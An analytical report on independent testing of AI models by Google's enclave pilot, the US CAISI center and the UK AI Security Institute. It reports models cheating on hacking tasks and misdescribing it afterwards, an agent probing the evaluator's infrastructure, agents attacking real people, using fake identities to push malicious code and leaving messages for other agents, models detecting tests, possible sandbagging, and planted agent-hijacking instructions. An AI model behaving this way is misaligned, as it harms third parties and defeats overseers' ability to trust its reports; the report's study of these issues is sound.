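Trask and colleagues publish no scores and don't say how many questions either evaluator asked, so the pilot provides no public information about whether the model was safe. It does show that a company and an outside evaluator can run a hidden test on a commercial model this way. That is progress from a 2024 rehearsal, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a dataset.

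The resources required are also unclear. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chips, and report no measurement of their own. They give no figures for money or staff time. They say computing is no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review now take more effort. A government that wanted to test dozens of models a year would have to make both much more routine.

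### How blind the test was

Google uses "double-blind" to mean that neither side could see the other's material. In medicine, the term means that neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the treatment. The pilot didn't meet that definition, because AVERI's staff knew whose model they were judging. Isaac and colleagues say without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is stronger than the technical report supports.

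The most serious gap is that AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and the software couldn't check all of it against the approved list. This was because the engineers found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components. AVERI knowingly accepted the gap, but code from the company under test handled the questions in readable form, so AVERI had to trust that the parts it couldn't inspect didn't copy them.

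Google also supplied the computer. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave protects users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. The cloud provider is usually a third party, but here it was the company being tested. The partners also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, so AVERI had to rely on Google's assurance that the machine was running the right software. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint either, because each build requires private signing keys.

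None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions. To do so deliberately, it would have had to hide code in a project that outside engineers were examining, and risk a scandal over a small model. The arrangement is probably much better at preventing accidental leaks, such as when a server logs every question and a later training run includes the logs. Such accidents may well be more common than deliberate cheating. But a public body couldn't rely on the pilot's version of the design to protect it from a company with a strong reason to cheat.

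### A small model, and maybe not the one on sale

Google calls the model "frontier class", which overstates its standing. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes a newer model in the same low-cost line that was already out a month before the pilot was announced. The tested model ran on a single graphics processor. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models will need many processors with encrypted connections between them, which they haven't yet tried.

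Even a perfect enclave couldn't show that the model under test was the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company has a reason to swap versions, because the model that does best in a safety test may not be the one that sells best. Attestation covers the software that starts the enclave, but Google loaded the weights afterwards, so it didn't cover them. Even if the enclave also took a fingerprint of the weights, customers would need a way to check that the company's ordinary servers use the same weights.

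Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. This would help people refer to the right version, but the company would still have to use the identifiers honestly. An evaluator could also put non-secret questions to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. Large differences would be a warning sign, although small ones could come from chance or from filters and instructions that the company adds to its product.

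Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also stop a test of hacking ability at once if the model tried to change its own weights or sandbox, because the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match. The attestation described above wouldn't be enough for this, since it takes fingerprints only as the software loads. The enclave would have to keep checking itself throughout the test to detect changes the model made in memory later.

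### Moving the enclave

Some of the pilot's weaknesses arose because the evaluator depended on the tested company's computers to run the enclave, and these are fairly easy to fix. NIST could run an enclave on its own machines for AITE, or a government could rent one from a cloud company that doesn't compete in the test. The developer would then have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of NIST's staff.

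Google's private code would be harder to deal with. The company would have to rewrite parts of it using open components, or let a reviewer whom both sides trust read it in confidence. It has little commercial reason to do either unless customers or governments start asking for such tests. The evaluators have some influence, but the pilot was largely Google's project. Half of the 30 people who signed the technical report worked at Google, including Trask, who also works for OpenMined. Google was also among OpenMined's early funders.

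## The US government's AI testing center

Besides AITE, NIST has another programme for testing general-purpose models, a center that has worked on the most advanced ones since 2024. Companies have let the center test some models before release. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings.

### One body, three names

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. The government announced it in November 2023 at an AI safety summit in Britain and placed it in NIST, according to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024, and the initial budget was $10 million. The institute had no regulatory power, so it could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed.

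In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said the center would still make sure commercial AI systems were secure.

By November 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The center must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology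 by foreign governments, so it defends the interests of some of the companies it tests.

Lutnick was able to re-establish the center by announcement, which suggests that it relies on his department's general powers rather than a specific law. If so, a later secretary could close it just as easily. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and the president appoints the heads of both.

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST is now also the acting director.

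### What the companies agree to

NIST (2026) summarised the center's agreements with developers in a March presentation. The center gets access to models before and after release. It shares its results with each developer in confidence, so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid the center's staff from attacking those safeguards.

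At that time the center had such agreements with three leading developers. On 5 May it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-CAISI-Google-Microsoft-xAI-May-2026* (2026).

These terms make it easier for a company to agree, but they don't seem to require anyone to tell the public anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. A company that enters NIST's face recognition tests accepts that NIST will publish the result. The AI center never had a comparable rule, so officials could apparently stop its reports in 2026 without breaking any agreement.

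The center also signs agreements with organisations that write tests, including the research groups METR, RAND and SecureBio. These organisations give the center access to private benchmarks, and it can share improved versions in return. This saves its small staff a lot of work, but the center has to trust its partners to keep the questions secret. One partner is Scale AI, the training-data company. NIST also lists a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the Singapore pilot.

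### How the center tested Kimi K3

In July 2026, the center and the UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, in stages that range from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and had until then been the best at hacking among open-weight models, which anyone can download. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

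The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and its builders had deliberately included a way to complete the attack.

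The gap on ExploitBench is too large to be due to chance. By the rule of three, a model that fails on all 41 independent flaws probably has a true success rate below about 7%, and the best models succeeded on 49%. The ten attempts on the network are less informative, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

The center also combines results from many tests on one scale. It borrows from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a simple version, the chance that a model solves a task is

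1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(*d* − *a*)/400</sup>)

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that had an even chance would now succeed 91% of the time. Kimi K3's place on the scale is especially uncertain because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

ExploitBench is public, so any of these models may have been trained on descriptions of the flaws. Such contamination might have widened the American lead, but it can't explain why Kimi K3 did badly, since it would have raised Kimi K3's score.

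Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights by 27 July. The evaluators published their results on the 23rd, so they had probably sent their questions to a copy of the model on someone else's servers. They say they ran only a selection of tests because of the hosting arrangements. They may have wanted to avoid exposing the private tests.

The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3 still had its safeguards, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This allows a fair comparison of the most each model can do. It is less helpful for judging what a criminal could do, because the American models sold to the public still have their safeguards.

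### Why the reports are about Chinese models

Since the center's first renaming, the models named in its published evaluations appear to have all been Chinese. This is partly because the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked NIST to study leading Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship. NIST's presentation of the plan's tasks lists no equivalent evaluation of American models.

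This selection can mislead readers even if every number is right. The center publishes weaknesses in Chinese models but shares its findings on American ones with their developers in confidence, so a buyer will think the difference between them is larger than it is. Some supporters like the reports for this reason. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Budd, praises the center's work on DeepSeek for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

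The center has a reasonable defence. Anyone can download these models, so it needs no company's permission to test them or publish the results. American businesses already use them and have a practical interest in knowing their flaws. The British institute, which doesn't answer to the US government, also put its name to the Kimi K3 results.

The center's findings are not all unfavorable to Chinese models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the center judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind the leading American models. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. CAISI (2026) added that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. An agency that only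 wanted to discredit Chinese AI would probably have left these results out. The measurements look credible, and any bias lies in which ones the public gets to see.

### Agents that cheat and attackers that adapt

The center has also published research on AI agents that try to raise their test scores by cheating, which they can do even when the questions are private.

Another project concerned agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in a file or email that an AI agent will later read. The center's staff built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They then planted attacks and tested whether the agent followed the hidden instructions.

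The center says security benchmarks often make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their approach when one fails. Its system therefore starts with some attacks, keeps the ones that work best, alters them and tries again. This measures how much effort it takes to break a model. A secret list of attacks stops developers from preparing for those attacks, but the list can still go out of date as attackers invent better ones. This limits the value of sequestered data more in security testing than in face recognition testing.

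### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave other agencies the leading role in testing AI models for hacking ability. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmarking process together. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

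The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. This looks like a demotion for CAISI in cyber testing, because in March NIST had described it as the government's hub for testing models and as chair of a task force that included the NSA. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the Commerce Secretary was not on the list of officials to consult until the White House revised the May draft. The same revision cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

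The order relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service points out that this leaves it unclear who has the money and staff to build the benchmark.

### The halt to public reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office is part of the White House, was reportedly one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some of his colleagues thought the order had given a new group the center's existing work. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

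The order contains no ban on publication, and the instruction to the center doesn't appear to be public. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June to ask him to allow publication, but he too cited the Journal as his source.

ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, but the center's publication record only partly fits that report. The center released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. NIST's list of the center's news also includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August, and newer guidance on preparing for incidents.

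So the halt was either narrower or shorter than the headlines suggest. It may have applied only to American models, or officials may have approved the Chinese reports one at a time. The center had published few separate reports on American models since 2024, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the halt has kept unpublished.

### The framework nobody outside can read

There is better evidence that the White House withheld the framework for voluntary testing. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

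The next day, staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Three unnamed sources told Axios that only participating companies would learn the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

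The National Cyber Director's office refused to give the documents to the Protect Democracy Project, the nonprofit that had sued for them, according to a letter seen by The Information. The claim that the White House is keeping the framework secret therefore no longer depends on anonymous sources.

### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that, according to two former government officials, the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. The claim fits the events of the summer, but the evidence for it is thinner, and no published document supports it.

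Some people quoted in the report thought the change might help, because a small unit close to the president could gain attention and money. They may be right, but an informal arrangement leaves few records, so if somebody softened a finding, outsiders would struggle to learn who did it or why.

In November, the president chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Cairncross as head of the office responsible for the framework (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, is to run the office until the Senate confirms her (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office in interim capacity*). Either could lift or extend the halt, because no published rule prevents it.

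### The case for secrecy

The government has security reasons for limiting what it publishes. According to the Journal's sources, officials worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report on models' hacking abilities could help an attacker choose which one to use. If a model is unreleased, foreign rivals can also learn from the report what an American company has achieved. Senator Budd accepted that adversaries might steal or sabotage AI technology, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

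Classification also helps to prevent contamination, provided the government doesn't send the questions to the company's own servers.

Critics mostly object to how much else is secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public won't learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or who gets early access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a concern that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, which is disputable because the order rules out mandatory licensing. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced hacking abilities, so companies may not feel entirely free to decline.

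The security argument is strong for the test questions and for detailed findings on unreleased models. It is much weaker for the framework's general rules, such as how a company qualifies as a trusted partner or who may see its model, because knowing them wouldn't help anyone attack a computer. The center can also publish useful findings without revealing much. The Kimi K3 assessment warned that a model due for free download could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself, but didn't explain how.

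### Political control or capture by industry

The silence could come from officials who want to control the information or from companies that want to avoid bad publicity. The Associated Press report mentions a fear that the White House will keep the center's findings quiet to please the technology industry.

The available evidence points more towards political control as the reason for the halt. White House officials reportedly gave the instruction. OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before, and by August it was asking policymakers to give the center more money. The administration also doesn't always do what AI companies want. It had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of the company's models.

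Industry seems to have had more influence over the framework. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft, while smaller ones were left out. The government's access period also shrank to 30 days after some industry officials lobbied for a 14-day period. Neither fact proves regulatory capture, because a voluntary scheme has to be acceptable to the companies that might join it, and the final period was still about twice as long as those officials wanted.

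Comparing what the center found with what it released would provide better evidence. If companies had captured the center, the missing reports would mostly be those in which American models did badly, and the center might have stopped running those tests altogether. Under political control, the center would probably also withhold results that the companies would gladly have advertised, or treat a company in favour with the White House more gently than one in a dispute with it. Records of who asked for the halt and the comments that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made on the draft framework would also help.

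## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same models as the American center. It still publishes findings that name American companies' models, which White House officials reportedly told the center to stop doing. But both rely on companies to volunteer their models.

### Origins, money and powers

The institute began in 2023 as the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's founding document, argued that governments needed to understand AI better to make good policy on it.

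In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for a minister. UK AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is about eight times the American center's and may grow. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced that the Budget had put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but didn't say how much would go to the institute.

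The institute has no legal power to demand a model from a company. Asked in a written question in October 2025 whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions, a minister stressed the institute's commitment to scientific research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

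### How a test before release works

A company first gives the institute access to an unreleased model. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI's account of a test that went wrong in July 2026, the institute can also have the company's safety filters switched off as a "trusted testing partner". Testers can then measure the most the model can do, including things the filters would normally block.

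The depth of access varies. In a study published that month, the institute could read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but lacked full access to the reasoning of the older GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The institute also doesn't appear to publish a standard length of access. Time matters because its researchers have found that models solve harder tasks when they can use more computation, so a test that is rushed or limits computation can underestimate a model's abilities.

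The institute builds many of its own tasks and keeps them private. It tests hacking ability with a suite of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, along with larger simulated networks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The model works on these tasks as an agent, writing commands that a virtual machine at the institute carries out. The incident report describes the virtual machines but not where the models themselves ran. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see the private tasks, as in any test through an API.

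A developer can publish the institute's results in its own system card, as Anthropic did with the tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The institute also publishes reports itself, some of which are unflattering. In September 2026 it announced that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

It isn't clear who has the final say on publication. Like the American center, the institute doesn't seem to have a public rule requiring it to release its results, so readers can't tell how many tests went unreported. In November 2026 Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the risks of AI. That made more information public, but ministers could also ask the institute to delay publication.

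### Public software, private tasks

The institute runs tests with Inspect, software that it wrote and released publicly in April 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of tasks and correct answers, a solver that controls how the model works on the tasks, and a scorer that marks the result.

In a hacking test, for example, the dataset might describe a simulated computer and contain the "flag", a hidden string of characters that the model has to find. The solver gives the model its tools and limits how long it can work. The scorer checks whether the model's answer matches the flag. The institute can keep the dataset private while outsiders run the same software on their own tasks, look for bugs and see how the software handles a half-finished answer. In November 2024 the institute also released a collection of dozens of ready-made tests.

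This is close to the division Truong and colleagues recommend, in which the design is public and the content is private. It is also more open than NIST's AITE, which publishes its scoring rules but hasn't released comparable software for running the tests.

Even when the software is open, readers need the settings for a particular test, such as the limit on computing, to interpret a score, and outsiders can't check whether a private task works. The institute has reported two hacking tests with faulty set-ups. One was impossible to solve, and in some runs of the other, the instructions misled the agent into believing that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task.

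### The cheating test

On 21 July 2026 the institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of whether models cheat on its hacking tasks. The study defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid. The models were allowed to hack, but only within the limits of each task, and nobody prompted them to cheat.

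Another language model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified. It can still miss cases, so they treat the rates of attempted cheating as minimums.

All five models attempted to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rates over 475 runs per model. I have converted these rates into numbers of runs below.

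| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 37 |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real. If the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The total of 475 would fit five attempts at each of the 95 narrow tasks, in which case the runs weren't fully independent and the true margins are wider. The institute found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

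The researchers then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often a model admitted the action but described it as allowed. The institute thinks some of these answers may reflect misunderstanding rather than lying.

The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. It often didn't mention the cheating, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

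### When the test subject can act

Unlike face recognition software, an agent can explore the machine it runs on, and sometimes the internet. Keeping the answers secret doesn't help if the agent can find them during the run (the acquired contamination described earlier) or make the scorer count a failed task as a success.

The institute's main defence against cheating is to have people read the records of its published capability tests. It says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results. This gives some reassurance about obvious cheating, but reviewers can't know how many cases they missed.

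Cheating makes a score harder to interpret even when reviewers catch it. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 without cheating, fails 48 and cheats on the other 12. If every cheat works and nobody notices, it scores 52%. If reviewers catch all 12 and count them as failures, it scores 40%. If they leave those tasks out, it scores 45%. The evaluator can't tell from any of these figures how many of the 12 the model could have solved without cheating, and so has to rerun them or publish a range.

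An agent can also threaten the evaluator's security. In the unsolvable test, a model set off an alert by trying to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, but the institute says it could have succeeded against a less secure system. A platform that stores years of private tasks could lose them this way.

A more serious incident came to light on 28 July. The institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute found no evidence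 of real-world harm.

One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. In doing so, the agent could have revealed private test material to anyone on the internet. One run could also affect the next, although the usual margins of error assume that runs are independent.

The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. It now requires testers to justify internet access. It is also adding more checks that tasks are solvable and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. These controls are a compromise, because real attackers have the internet and a sealed test may understate what a model could do for them.

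### Evaluation awareness

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently, even if it has never seen the questions. Keeping a test secret stops a model from recognising it from its training data, but a new test can still look artificial.

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for signs that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, can tell tests from real use. As a model reads a prompt, its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The probes could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use, and they correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. This shows that the model's internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not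 that the difference affects its behaviour.

The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It also tested how well the models could tell such scenarios from real use. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in the institute's testing, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relied on what the models wrote would therefore have noticed less awareness in the newer one.

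AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute therefore rarely observed the model without that suspicion in these tests. The figure doesn't show whether the model was sure, how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use, or whether the suspicion changed its behavior.

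A simple calculation shows why those missing facts matter. Let *q* be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, and *u* the share of ordinary conversations in which it does. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test and *m*<sub>0</sub> its rate when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise similar, the rate in ordinary use exceeds the rate in the test by

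(*q* − *u*) × (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)

Suppose a model is suspicious in 96% of test cases (*q*) and 10% of cases in ordinary use (*u*), and misbehaves 1% of the time when suspicious and 5% when not. It would misbehave in about 1.2% of test cases but 4.6% of cases in ordinary use. The gap would disappear, even with *q* at 96%, if suspicion did not affect the model's behaviour or if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use.

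The evaluator would struggle to measure *m*<sub>0</sub> from the test alone. At a suspicion rate of 96%, only 20 of 500 cases would be free of suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 includes almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

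Suspicion may also make a model behave worse. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because the model had used the same excuse when the people were real.

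Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

Awareness of being tested is probably a smaller problem for tests of ability. A model that finds a hidden flag has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test. But a model might deliberately do badly to hide an ability, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

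Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or change a model's internal activity to reduce its evaluation awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for the second method. The developer has to grant that access, so evaluation awareness makes the institute more dependent on the companies whose models it tests.

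### Companies and ministers

Some of the institute's leaders used to work for those companies. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister. In September 2026 she also became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Between them, the institute's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

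A public body has reason to hire from the leading AI companies, because few other employers can teach people how AI models work. Staff leaving the public body for those companies are a greater concern, because a tester who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to upset it.

The institute also partners with the companies. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. These projects may improve the companies' safeguards, but they also give the institute more to lose if a company takes offence at a report.

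Ministers have their own priorities. The 2025 announcement of the new name, in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, presented the institute as a way to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy", but an honest evaluator may sometimes have to reduce confidence in a product. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had removed bias in AI from the institute's scope. Under the definition used here, such a removal is political control over what an evaluator tests, even if nobody alters a result.

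Parliament could act as a check on ministers, but it has had trouble getting the institute's attention. In 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then proposed a date when members would be away.

Still, the institute has published awkward findings about its partners' models and a detailed account of its own failure in July. Its letter to Burnham warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning does not seem designed to increase uptake.

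### The case for voluntary access

The government argues that cooperation gets the institute better access. In a parliamentary exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access".

This argument has some merit. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but testers also benefit from engineers who explain how it works, switch off its filters and help to investigate strange results. A company that saw the institute as an opponent might do only what the law required. After the July incident, for example, Anthropic and the institute worked together. Anthropic investigated its model's behaviour in parallel, and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) presented the company's findings on the same day as the institute's analysis appeared.

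The weakness is that companies can offer different amounts of access, or none. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She was pressing ministers about mandatory vetting. Her example doesn't show that the institute tested Grok and missed the problem, and no title on its blog mentions Grok or xAI. Even if the institute had tested Grok and found the problem, it couldn't have blocked the release.

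A law could set a minimum, such as access to every model above a certain capability for a fixed number of weeks, and leave closer cooperation voluntary. Companies that already work with the institute would lose little, and the law would mainly affect those that now choose not to.

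## What keeps an evaluator independent of those it tests

The British and American AI institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and several of the British institute's leaders came from the companies it tests. Economists and political scientists have long studied how this kind of dependence can lead a public body to serve the industry it oversees, but they disagree about how often this happens.

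### How capture is supposed to work

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that companies often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves: subsidise them, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products and fix prices. He thought an industry would usually prefer limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidy.

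He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Voters tolerate such rules because each of them loses little. Stigler estimated that American oil import quotas cost at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 a person. Few people will organise over $25, but a handful of oil companies will work hard to keep their share of $5 billion. A compact group can more easily pay for lobbying and campaigns, and reward officials with jobs after they leave office (ProMarket, 2021).

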